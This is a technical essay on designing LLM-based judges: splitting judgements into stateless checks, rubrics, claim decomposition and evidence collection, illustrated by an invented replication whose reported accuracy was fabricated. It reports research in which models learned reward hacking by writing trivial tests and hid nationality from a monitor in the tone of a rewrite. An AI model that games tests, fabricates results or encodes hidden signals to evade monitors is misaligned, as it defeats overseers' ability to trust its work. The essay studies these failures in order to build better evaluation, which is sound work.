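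Christiano considered this danger in amplification, where a persuasive but harmful argument could corrupt one copy and then spread to others. To defend against it, he proposed restricting how much any worker could read. He speculated that a worker would probably be safe if it could receive only about $10^8$ different inputs, and probably unsafe at $10^{30}$. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 already make $10^8$ combinations, and eight make $10^{32}$. At the lower figure, people could in principle examine the worker's response to every possible input. But someone who sees only two words at a time can't use most of what they know, and will translate a sentence badly, for instance. A check that reads 8,000 tokens has far more possible inputs than either figure, so this defence can't protect it.

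Restricting what a judge reads also makes its judgement worse. Xu and Hubinger adapt an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda is persuaded by it and approves, while one who doesn't read it is worse at predicting what the novel will do. Splitting the evidence has the same trade-off. If only three calls see the plotting script, the false comment can mislead only those three, but no other call can notice the figure typed in by hand.

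### The splitter and the aggregator keep state

Although the individual calls have no memory, the system as a whole does. The splitter decides what question each call answers. If no question covers the training log, 116 honest answers can still add up to the wrong grade. Whatever selects the files for each call has similar influence over the result. A fixed formula combines the verdicts the same way whatever grade results, but a model that reads all the verdicts and writes a grade can discount some of them to reach a particular result.

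Radhakrishnan and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. The calls that answered subquestions didn't normally see the user's wrong suggestion, yet accuracy still fell by 9.2 points. The suggestion was part of the original question, which the model saw when it wrote the subquestions and again when it chose the final answer. The remaining bias most likely entered at those two stages.

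A splitter can also learn to ask easy questions. In *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote the code. It earned reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests that it had not written. A rubric that people write before the work exists, as in PaperBench, avoids this problem.

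### Stateless in use, but trained together

A developer can run every call in a fresh context and still have trained the calls as a team. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a sequence of steps and adjusts the model to raise the total. At step $t$ it favours the action with the highest expected value of

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for that step and $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early step therefore gets credit for helping a later one, even if the later call remembers nothing.

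Farquhar and colleagues tested this with loan applications. In the first step, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any discussion of nationality. In the second step, the model accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the correct decision always followed nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time, so a model could gain a lot by secretly passing nationality to the second step.

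With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, performance fell sharply, which confirmed that the decisions depended on it. One applicant, a teacher, earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. The rewrite mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application described her as Welsh, but "very little disposable income" when it described her as English. The second step needed no memory of the first, because training had built the signal into the weights that both steps used.

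Farquhar and colleagues propose training a model with a reward of only $r^I_t + r^A_t$ for each step, where $r^I_t$ is the step's immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the step will be later. They call this *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. A model trained this way made decent loan decisions, about as good as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

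The approval must not depend on outcomes. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers scored each rewritten application by giving it to a frozen copy of the model and grading the copy's loan decision. The frozen copy could not learn to cooperate, but the model learned to sway it through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

A judging system could have the same problem. Suppose a developer trains the splitter and the checks together on whether the final grade matches that of human graders, and these graders tend to overrate long reports. The splitter may then learn to word its questions so that long reports pass. The checks may learn to answer for the overall grade instead of their own question, even if they never read one another's output. The developer can avoid rewarding this by scoring each check only against an expert's verdict on its own requirement,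 which is practical when requirements are small. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than overseers can evaluate accurately, and PaperBench's requirements are about that size. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* points out that it is generally hard to decide how far ahead a system may plan, since a short horizon can make it uncompetitive and a long one leaves room for deception. The choice is easier for a narrow check, whose natural horizon is one verdict.

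Myopic training doesn't prevent cheating that fits into a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. The model still has an incentive at each step to mislead whoever approves it. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged, and Xu and Hubinger warn that myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic model. The method may also reduce performance, and in January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

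Removing memory therefore leaves bad dispositions and shared errors in place, but it should make them easier to measure. A developer can plant a known error in finished work, such as a wrong learning rate, and run the relevant check a few hundred times. Each call starts with no record of earlier calls, so the model can't use one to detect that the test is over and change its behaviour. It might still recognise a test from the text it is given, so the planted errors have to resemble the ones that agents really make.

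## How is a judgement split into checks?

A splitter can cut up the standard, the text or the reasoning, and each cut exposes different mistakes. Take three sentences from the report in the invented replication:

> We trained the network for 30 epochs with the learning rate given in the paper. It reached 91 per cent accuracy on the test set, within a point of the published figure. The paper's result therefore replicates.

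Suppose the published figure is 91.6 per cent and the run used the paper's learning rate. But the run crashed after ten epochs (passes through the training data), and the 91 per cent comes from a number typed into the plotting script.

### Cutting up the standard

Most checklists start from the standard. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) turns broad qualities such as fluency into yes/no questions for judging summaries and dialogue. People first divided each quality into narrower parts (for example, fluency included grammar and completeness) and wrote a seed question for each part, like "Are all words spelled correctly?" GPT-4o then added more specific questions, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly, and questions from other angles, such as whether every sentence is complete. A filter then removed questions that were redundant, belonged to a different quality, or didn't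 indicate better text when answered "yes". The score is the share of "yes" answers.

Lee and colleagues kept people in charge of choosing the parts because models given that job confused qualities such as coherence and fluency. A mistake in choosing a part affects every question written under it.

CheckEval uses narrow questions but groups related ones in one prompt, because asking them separately made no noticeable difference in a pilot. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026), a software library that includes ten published checklist methods, lets the user choose between grouped and separate questions.

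CheckEval uses the same questions for every summary, while other methods generate a new list for each task. TICK (Cook et al., 2024) has a model turn the task's instructions directly into yes/no questions. A contrastive method instead generates answers of varying quality and asks a model what separates the good ones from the bad. Zhou and Tan tested both on 100 pairs of answers for which the preferred answer was known. The TICK checklist scored the preferred answer higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and equal in 15. The contrastive checklist scored it higher in 70, lower in 16 and equal in 14. The difference is too small to rank the methods on a sample of this size. The ties show a limit of short checklists, since two answers that meet the same number of items get the same score even if one is clearly better.

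Where mistakes are costly, experts write the items. For HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and the negative ones describe things a response should not do, such as giving dangerous advice. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a general toolkit for rubric grading, use a score of the same form:

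$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, $v_i$ is 1 if the criterion is met and 0 if not, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rubric for the replication gives 2 points for using the paper's learning rate, 3 for completing 30 epochs and 5 for reporting an accuracy within a point of the published one. The passage earns 7 of 10 points, even though its main result is invented. Adding a criterion worth −8 for any reported figure that no run produced lowers the total to −1, and the score to 0. A rubric writer can get the first three criteria from the paper, but will only think of the fourth after considering how an agent might cheat.

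In PaperBench's tree of requirements, each node's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose the top node has two equally weighted branches, training and results, and the splitter divides training into ten equally weighted requirements and results into two. Each training requirement is then worth 5 per cent of the grade and each results requirement 25 per cent. In a flat count like CheckEval's, each of the twelve would be worth 8.3 per cent, and training would make up five-sixths of the grade only because the splitter had divided it more finely.

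### Cutting up the text

The second approach splits the judgement by the claims the work makes. Its best-known form is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which measures how much of a model-written biography is true. Sentences were too large a unit to check, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Instead, a model drafted a list of atomic claims from each biography, and human annotators corrected it. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.

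If $A_y$ is the list of atomic claims in a text $y$, and $C$ is the source for checking them, the text's score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average over all the requests it answers. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each and scored 58 per cent. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which splits the text, retrieves passages from the source and has a model judge each claim. Its estimates of a model's overall score were within 2 points of the human ones. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the same two stages of generating claims and validating them.

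A claim cut from a text may no longer make sense alone. "It reached 91 per cent accuracy" doesn't identify what reached it, and a fresh call has no earlier sentence to consult. Later methods therefore add a rewriting stage. In SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), a model revises each claim to stand alone and discards irrelevant ones before looking for evidence. For the passage from the replication, the result might be:

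| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Do the log, code and paper support it? |
|---|---|
| The replication trained its network for 30 epochs | No, the log stops after ten |
| The replication used the learning rate given in the paper | Yes |
| The replication's network reached 91 per cent accuracy on the test set | No, the number appears only in the plotting script |
| An accuracy of 91 per cent is within a point of the paper's | Yes |
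| The replication reproduced the paper's result | No |

Two of the five claims have support, so the score is 40 per cent. If the splitter had left the first sentence whole, it would have counted as one false claim, and the score would have been 25 per cent. The text is the same in both cases, so scores are comparable only between texts divided by the same splitter.

FActScore assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions fit biographies and Wikipedia reasonably well, but they fit an agent's work badly. The claim about 91 per cent accuracy matters far more than the one about the learning rate. The source is also a collection of files that the agent itself produced, and a judge needs to notice if the log contradicts the plotting script. A check that retrieved only the script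 would mark the accuracy claim as supported.

The formula also measures only precision, the share of stated claims that are right. An agent could raise its score from 40 to 50 per cent by deleting the unsupported claim "for 30 epochs", which leaves two supported claims out of four. Checks written from the standard don't reward that deletion, because they include the question about 30 epochs whether or not the report mentions them.

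### Cutting up the reasoning

In proofs and work logs, later steps rely on earlier ones. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 number the facts in a question, then solve it in numbered steps, listing after each step the facts and earlier steps it relied on. They checked each step with a fresh prompt that contained only the step, its listed premises and an instruction to decide whether the step followed from them. They counted a solution as valid only if every step was valid.

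The report's argument can be written in the same form, as three steps. The first infers from the plotting script that the network reached 91 per cent. The second infers from this and the published 91.6 that the two figures are within a point of each other. The third concludes that the result replicates. Only the first step is bad, because a number in a plotting script isn't a measurement. The other two are sound given their premises. If the splitter had listed "the network reached 91 per cent" as a given fact, every remaining step would have passed.

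Ling and colleagues compared several ways of checking on six sets of problems, with equal numbers of valid and flawed examples:

| What the prompt contained | Valid reasoning accepted | Flawed reasoning rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole solution, with two worked examples | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step and everything before it, with one example | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step and only its premises, with one example | 85% | 54% | 69% |
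| One step and only its premises, no example | 75% | 31% | 53% |

Guessing would average 50 per cent, so GPT-3.5 was almost useless when it read whole solutions. It accepted nearly all of them. The solutions in that row were in ordinary prose, so it differs from the other rows in format as well as in the amount of text. In the other rows, which are easier to compare, narrowing the check by leaving out irrelevant premises added 12 points, and including one worked example of a check added 16.

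Checking step by step gave no improvement on problems that involved joining the last letters of several words, probably because each step depends on all the earlier ones and there is nothing irrelevant to remove. Step checks also missed misreadings of the question. One problem asked how many penny coins someone had, but the model also converted her quarters into pennies, and its later steps followed correctly from that mistake.

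Current models are far stronger, but published proofs rarely list the premises of each step. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof into modules $(P, c, \pi)$, where $P$ is the set of premises, $c$ the conclusion and $\pi$ the argument from one to the other, all in ordinary language. A separate call checks each module. It also receives the premises and conclusions of any other modules the argument uses, and assumes those modules are correct because other calls check them. Another model combines the error reports into a verdict.

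In one proof about a set $S$, an earlier result showed that $S$ can't contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later lemma used it as though all non-zero members of $S$ had the same sign, which is much stronger ($\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first condition but not the second). This error is easy to miss in a long proof. The rewritten version put the earlier result directly beside the argument that misused it, and the check caught the error.

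Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Grading each step of the original proof in a separate call worked less well than the full method, whether each call saw the whole proof or only the step. Grading the rewritten proof in a single call also worked less well than the full method, but better than grading the original in a single call. So some of the improvement comes from stating the premises, and a designer can get that part of the improvement without splitting the judgement into separate calls.

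Even if every step check is correct, a proof can pass them all and still be incomplete. Experts who reviewed 137 proofs for *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps people write proofs, found 57 with at least one wrong step and 24 in which every step was right but the proof was incomplete. A rule that accepts a proof when all its steps pass would accept those 24, which are 30 per cent of the faulty proofs. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) checks for this by collecting the steps judged true, dropping those that add nothing new, and testing whether the rest establish the conclusion. This coverage check needs a call that receives all the remaining steps together.

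Agents' work logs are harder to divide than proofs, because the meaning of a step often depends on what the agent was trying to do. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model splits each task into subgoals, and a judge decides for every step which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

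The first judge used a separate call for every pairing of a step with a subgoal. The average log has 55 steps and the average task nine subgoals, so the first of the four questions alone took about 500 calls. The judge also ignored the order of the subgoals, although that order rules out most of the pairings. Next, Wang and colleagues included in each call the subgoals pursued in earlier steps. This reduced the number to one call per step, but the calls had to run in sequence, and each mostly reused the results of earlier calls. Finally, they put the whole log, with up to hundreds of screenshots, into one request. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, this design agreed with the human labels on whether a subgoal was completed 94.1 per cent of the time, close to a second human's 95.6 per cent. They kept the small questions but dropped the separate calls because of cost, delay and dependence between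 steps, and they don't report that the separate calls were less accurate.

### Faults in the cutting

The simplest fault is a word that refers to something the check doesn't include, such as "it" in the replication report. A requirement can have the same problem. A fresh call can't answer "Does the second experiment use the same settings?" without the rest of the rubric, which makes clear which experiment and settings are meant.

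Another mistake is to combine two questions in one check. If a check asks whether the script uses the paper's learning rate and batch size, and only one is right, a yes or a no would be misleading. Wang and colleagues prohibit this in their splitting prompt. Each subgoal must have one objective, require one application and be something the agent either completes or doesn't, and a goal of the form "do A and B" becomes two subgoals. Human annotators then corrected the list so that its items didn't overlap and together covered the whole task.

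When checks overlap, the same fact is counted more than once. A rubric might ask whether the report states a test accuracy, whether a figure shows it, and whether it is within a point of the published one. The typed-in 0.91 then earns credit three times. AutoChecklist can merge such duplicates by measuring how similar the questions are in meaning and having a model combine the close ones. This is risky when judging agents' work, because questions that differ by one word can check different things. Merging "Does the report give an accuracy of 91 per cent?" with "Does the log give an accuracy of 91 per cent?" would remove the only question that exposes the invented number.

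Splitters also add requirements that the task never stated, and some of these belong in the checks. *TRUEBench* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025) discusses a request to translate a passage into Chinese that stated only that the output should contain nothing but the translation and that the numbers should be translated too. A translation could meet both requirements and still change the passage's meaning. The annotators therefore also wrote down unstated expectations, drawing partly on responses from various models. A model then looked for items that were wrong, unnecessary or missing, and the annotators revised the list until no defects remained.

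A model can also invent requirements when it splits a judgement. For the replication task, it might ask whether the report gives confidence intervals, because good papers often do, although the original paper had none. Work that did everything asked would then lose marks. A split can also leave out a convention so familiar that nobody writes it down. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an agent that writes out the premises and outside theorems behind every step of a proof. It rejected all ten invalid proofs in the test, while a judge reading each proof as a whole rejected eight. But it also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs, in one case because it would not assume that a certain kind of group is linear, which specialists take for granted. Sun's agent remembers the status of every step, so this isn't evidence about stateless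 calls, but a call that gets only the written premises would have the same difficulty.

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) discarded 34.9 per cent of its 12,920 yes/no criteria as faulty. GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria for 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, and *Prosa* then filtered them using the answers of 16 models. The filter removed criteria that every model passed or every model failed, criteria that the best two models failed and the worst one passed, and criteria whose verdict changed when the same judge repeated the same check.

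Some of those criteria could still be useful for other purposes. Prosa ranks models, and a criterion that all 16 pass doesn't help tell them apart. A judge deciding whether to accept a piece of work may still need that criterion, just as a car inspection includes the brakes although nearly every car passes. Removing criteria that contradict the overall ranking also makes the ranking look more consistent than it was. For a judge of single works, removing unstable criteria is the safest of these filters, since a question that gets different answers from identical prompts is probably too vague.

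Checklist items written by people aren't reliably better than those generated by a model. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklists don't always improve evaluation, and that the items it classed as negative often overlapped with human-written ones.

### How finely to cut

*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) argues against cutting claims as finely as possible, even if small questions are easier. It proposes that a claim should be able to stand alone, and that rewriting should add as little as possible. These aims conflict. "It reached 91 per cent accuracy" needs a subject, and "the replication's network" is enough. If a splitter instead writes "the network trained for 30 epochs with the paper's learning rate reached 91 per cent accuracy", it puts the false statement about epochs inside the claim about accuracy. The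 claim would then fail even if the accuracy were genuine, and the report would lose marks twice for one error. In the paper's tests, claims with a moderate amount of added context balanced brevity and accurate verification well when names or references were ambiguous.

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examines why splitting claims improved fact-checking in some studies and worsened it in others. It attributes the difference to a trade-off between the accuracy gained from easier questions and the noise introduced by the splitter, which may omit information, distort it or produce redundant claims. Splitting a text that is already simple adds little accuracy and can still introduce these errors. A stronger judge also gains less from splitting because it needs less help with complex claims.

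Barkallah and colleagues' results with newer models support the same conclusion. Their modules, each a complete small argument with its premises, worked better than the single steps of the original proof. The useful unit seems to be the smallest one that contains everything needed to judge it. For the replication, this suggests using one check that compares the accuracy in the report with the accuracy in the log, rather than two checks that each look up one number without comparing them.

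Some questions also stay hard however narrow the check is. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade research reports against 931 expert-written criteria, one criterion per call. The models disagreed on about 14 to 15 per cent of criteria about listing things or going into depth, and on 28 per cent of those about critical analysis. A question like "Does the report weigh the method's weaknesses?" can't be answered without judging the whole report.

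Sun's agent can divide a step further during the check if the step turns out to contain several leaps. A panel with prewritten questions can't do this, so its designer has to find the right size for the questions beforehand, by trying them on finished work and rewriting those that people or repeated calls answer inconsistently.

### What a check's prompt must contain

A fresh call knows only what its prompt tells it. For the most important question about the passage, the prompt might read:

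> Requirement: a training log or results file from this replication records a test accuracy that rounds to 91 per cent. A number that appears only in the report, a figure or a plotting script does not count. The complete training log and all results files are below. Answer "met", "not met" or "cannot assess", and quote the line that decides it.

The prompt names the replication, so it can be understood without any earlier sentence. It specifies the required precision and rules out the most likely wrong reason for a pass. It also states that the log is complete, because otherwise a missing result could just mean that a page was missing. A prompt for checking a step in an argument would also need the premises, and one for checking a claim about the paper would need the relevant passage.

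The third answer matters because a check that couldn't be done shouldn't count as a pass. Ling and colleagues, however, counted replies such as "not applicable" as "yes". Autorubric has a separate verdict for criteria that a call can't assess, and lets the user decide how it affects the score. It also requires a one- or two-sentence reason that cites evidence. The stated reason may not be what produced the verdict, but a person can look up a quoted line in seconds.

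Worked examples help too, though less with recent models than they did with GPT-3.5. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade students' chemistry answers against 27 yes/no criteria. Adding five graded examples, chosen to balance met and unmet verdicts so that the model wouldn't learn to favour one, raised accuracy from 78.0 to 80.7 per cent. Of the 819 decisions, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

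The prompt should leave out other calls' verdicts and, where possible, the work's own answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that models tend to agree with a claim stated in the question. This suggests asking what test accuracy the log records and having a program compare the reply with the reported 91. If the prompt includes the real log, the call would find that training stopped after ten epochs and that no test accuracy is recorded after that. If the prompt includes only the report, the right answer is "cannot assess", and something else has to find the log.

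## Who gathers the evidence if no judge is an agent?

An agentic judge can find evidence such as a training log on its own, but a stateless call has only its prompt, so another part of the system has to choose which files, database records or web pages to include.

The choice matters most when everything the agent wrote agrees. Suppose the agent in the invented replication also kept an activity log. The log records that the final evaluation gave 91 per cent accuracy and that the agent saved the result to a file, but the results folder contains no such file. The report, the activity log and the plotting script all give that figure, so a judge that reads only those three has little reason to doubt it. The contradiction appears only in a listing of the folder and in the training log, which stops after ten epochs.

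### Why judges became agents

In the November 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence that a judge's prompt may lack. One is the outcome of the work, such as the contents of a database or the result of running the code. The other is facts outside the model's knowledge, such as whether a recommended dose matches current prescribing information. If the prompt lacks either kind, a judge can't get it by reading the prompt more carefully.

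Zhuge and colleagues built the original Agent-as-a-Judge to obtain the first kind. They tested it on 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements, such as saving a forecast plot to a named file. When judging one coding agent's work, it agreed with the human consensus on 90 per cent of requirements, while an ordinary LLM judge agreed on 60 per cent.

They also added its modules one at a time. A module that only answered the question reached 65 per cent agreement. Adding a map of the project's files raised this to 76, the ability to read the files to 82, and a module that located the file relevant to each requirement to 90. A code search module then lowered agreement to 86, probably because it brought in irrelevant passages, so they dropped it. Planning and memory, added later, also lowered it slightly. Nearly all the benefit came from giving the model the right file, and very little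 from letting it plan its own investigation. The projects were small, with a few hundred lines of code, so planning might help more in larger ones.

### What tools add for the same model

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how much looking things up helps, by comparing the same model with and without tools. Its 155 tasks involve web research, changing files or databases, or editing office documents, and it includes 516 recorded attempts by AI agents. For all but the web research tasks, the researchers replayed each agent's actions to restore the final state so the judge could inspect it.

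With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3, about 13 points each. DeepSeek with tools beat every model without them. GPT-5 mini with tools still scored below Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 75.1 from the text alone.

The gains varied a lot. GPT-5 mini improved by 31 points on presentations but by less than 2 on databases. In a smaller follow-up, tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks from 69.8 to 62.7.

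The kind of error matters too, because a judge that should catch an invented accuracy figure needs a low rate of false passes, and tools don't ensure that. On file tasks, tools cut DeepSeek's false fails from 30 to 9 per cent, but it still passed about half of the failed attempts. On the harder web research tasks, its false passes rose from 21 to 36 per cent with tools. GPT-5 mini did better, with fewer false passes in six of the seven categories.

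A judge with tools still has to decide where to look. In one task, an agent had to collect every 2024 date from a set of files into a timeline. The judge opened the timeline, read three of the source files and compared a few entries. It could easily have failed to notice that the agent had left out a date from a fourth file. In another case, the judge read a whole code file but never checked the layer that contained the bug. Shi and colleagues classify this as misreading a tool's output, which is the most common error on file tasks in their analysis of DeepSeek. Failing to call a tool, or calling the wrong one, accounts for only about 7 per cent of errors on those tasks.

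You and colleagues' comparison gives a less favourable picture of agentic judges. They collected or reproduced scores on three benchmarks in which a judge chooses the better of two fixed answers:

| Judges | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, trained to use tools while judging | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Four other agentic judges | 52.0 to 87.6 | 50.2 to 66.9 | 44.8 to 51.9 |
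| Three non-agentic judges trained to reason | 80.1 to 86.0 | 70.4 to 73.9 | 64.6 to 67.7 |

These judges also differ in their underlying models and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of tools as AJ-Bench does, but the two sets of results are compatible. When the prompt already holds most of what the judge needs, as with two short answers to a maths question, searching helps less. An agentic judge is most useful when the deciding evidence is outside the prompt, and a designer who can add that evidence by other means has less need for one.

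### Scripts that run before the judge

A program can collect much of this evidence without a model. For each run, *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records a trace of the agent's actions, logs from the services it contacted, and a snapshot of the environment after it finished, all outside the agent's view. Code then checks objective requirements, such as whether the agent took a forbidden action, and a model judges matters such as the quality of the writing.

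They compared this system with a single call to Gemini 3 Flash, which read the full transcript and the source code of the grading program but not the service logs or the snapshot. The call missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full system detected, and 15 of 118 failures to recover from errors.

When Ye and colleagues added the logs to the call's prompt, it still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms, so a lack of logs doesn't explain the misses. The full system had found the violations by matching every tool call against a written rule, but the model applied the rule unreliably and sometimes excused what the agent had done. If a question has an exact answer, a script can both fetch the evidence and give the verdict.

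The script's author decides what to examine, usually before the work exists, and no persuasive comment in the work can change that decision. In the replication, a script that looks in the results folder for a recorded test accuracy will always find it missing, while one that takes the accuracy from the report will always confirm 91 per cent. The outcome depends on whether the author considered that an agent might report a result it never obtained.

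### A fixed query

Scripts work less well when the evidence is a large collection of text. A designer can instead fix the search query, for example by using the claim itself. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed queries with more adaptive ways of searching, using a 9-billion-parameter model and 293 claims. In the simplest design, a program ran one search and passed at most eight passages to a judge, which saw nothing else. In the most flexible design, an agent chose up to six searches per claim and decided which passages the judge would read.

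When the stores contained only evidence that human annotators had selected, one search found all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The adaptive designs used two to nine times as many model calls for no consistent gain. With the full sources, including about twenty million Wikipedia passages, the single search lost 17 to 29 points of accuracy. The adaptive designs didn't recover that loss, though a stronger model might search better.

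*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares a single search with an agent that could ask for a second one. The agent got six more claims right on a set of 63 and two fewer on a set of 55. Given the correct evidence, the same model was 87 and 71 per cent accurate on the two sets, compared with 48 and 56 per cent for the agent. Finding the right passages therefore mattered much more than being allowed to search twice.

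Better searching can't help if the evidence is already in the prompt. With the small stores, Pavlíček and colleagues' single-search system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that were clearly supported or refuted. The judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. It declined to decide in 15 cases, and in the other 18 it reached a definite verdict that the program's validation rules then overturned. In one of those 18, the judge correctly reasoned that a passage refuted the claim but entered "supported" in the verdict field. A rule detected the mismatch and replaced the verdict with "not enough information". Designers should check for errors like these before they build a more complex collector.

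With a fixed query, the claim's wording and the ranking formula determine what the judge reads, which is a serious weakness in the replication. A search for "the network reached 91 per cent accuracy" will favour passages that repeat those words, which are in the report, the activity log and the plotting script. A missing file can't appear in the results. The designer could add fixed queries for the folder's contents and the end of the training log, but would have to foresee the need for them, as someone writing a script would.

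### A short search for each claim

SAFE, the fact-checker from the previous section, lets a model choose its search queries but limits how many it can make. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. After the claims have been split, rewritten and filtered, the model searches Google for evidence on each one, five times by default. It sees the earlier results when it writes the next query, and after the last search it decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE therefore works as a small agent for each claim and carries nothing over to the next.

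Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE with FActScore and with BAFE, their own simpler successor. BAFE first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page, then makes one Google search for any claim that the page doesn't support. They tested all three on 786 claims from biographies:

| Method | Agreement with human annotators | Cost per text | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, one Wikipedia page | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
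| SAFE, five searches per claim | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE, Wikipedia and then one search | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the added text also distracted the model. Biographies suit BAFE because a person's Wikipedia page covers many of the claims.

Other successors have either reduced searching or brought back an agentic judge for each claim. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact first lets the model settle claims it is confident about, then searches for the rest and gives the model longer passages to check them against. The judge in *DeepFact* (2026) reads the whole report for context, asks detailed questions about each document it finds, and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or runs out of budget. The fact-checking agent in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) also keeps the surrounding passage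 and the original task in view while it checks each statement.

One search is probably not enough for the replication. A model looking for the 91 per cent figure would first find the activity log, which names a results file. A second search could show that the file doesn't exist. With only one search, the model would stop at the log and probably pass the claim. One search was enough for biographies because the answer was usually on a page about the person, but here the model needs the log to know which file to look for.

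### A collector that may not grade

The remaining option is to let a model explore freely but leave the verdict to something else. *EVIDENT* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, separates collecting evidence from reaching a verdict. The first step lists what the agent's screenshots show, such as prices, dates and selected buttons. During this step, the model may not decide whether the task succeeded, compare the screenshots with the agent's answer or infer anything they don't show. The agent's own thoughts count only if the screenshots confirm them. But the agent under review chose which screens to open, so the evidence can't include a page it never visited.

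*Trace2Eval* (2026) uses a similar division for software. Static analysis and agents that run the program collect evidence, and a separate judge grades it against a fixed rubric. The judge distinguishes defects in the work from failures to collect evidence, so a crashed collector doesn't count against the work. The same work can get different grades because the collectors may look in different places and the judge may interpret the evidence differently. The process therefore runs several times.

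In *Verify by Doing* (2026), several evaluators inspect competing results, and a fixed selector uses their findings to choose among the results. In one spreadsheet task, reading the cells revealed relationships that a check of the column headers had not tested. If the evaluators had stopped at the headers, the selector would have had no information about those relationships. The evaluators also assess what each finding shows, so they already do some of the judging.

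Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist until someone creates it. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) evaluates agents in a simulated world. Its judge studies the scene, plans a situation that should reveal whether an agent meets a criterion, and states in advance what would count as a pass, a fail or insufficient evidence. A designer could write fixed test situations instead, but those couldn't adapt to what had just happened in the simulation.

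### Choosing evidence is judging

A collector that is forbidden to grade still has a great deal of influence over the verdict, because it chooses which evidence to pass on. If an honest check of the same claim would return "met" for one permitted selection of the available evidence and "not met" for another, the collector can determine the verdict by choosing between them.

Suppose a check on the 91 per cent figure has room for three of five items: the report, the activity log, the plotting script, the folder listing and the training log. Only one of the ten possible selections leaves out both the listing and the training log, so a collector that chose at random would miss the contradiction one time in ten. A collector that ranked the items by similarity to the claim would probably miss it every time, because the three items that repeat the figure would rank highest. A biased collector could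 choose the same three items, and its selection would look relevant.

| Design | Who or what chooses the evidence? | Does it find the missing result? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic judge | The judge, as it works | Yes, if it follows the activity log to the folder |
| Script | Its author, beforehand | Yes, if the author thought to check the saved files |
| Single search using the claim | The claim's wording and the ranking formula | Probably not |
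| Up to five searches per claim | A model, separately for each claim | Probably, on the second or third search |
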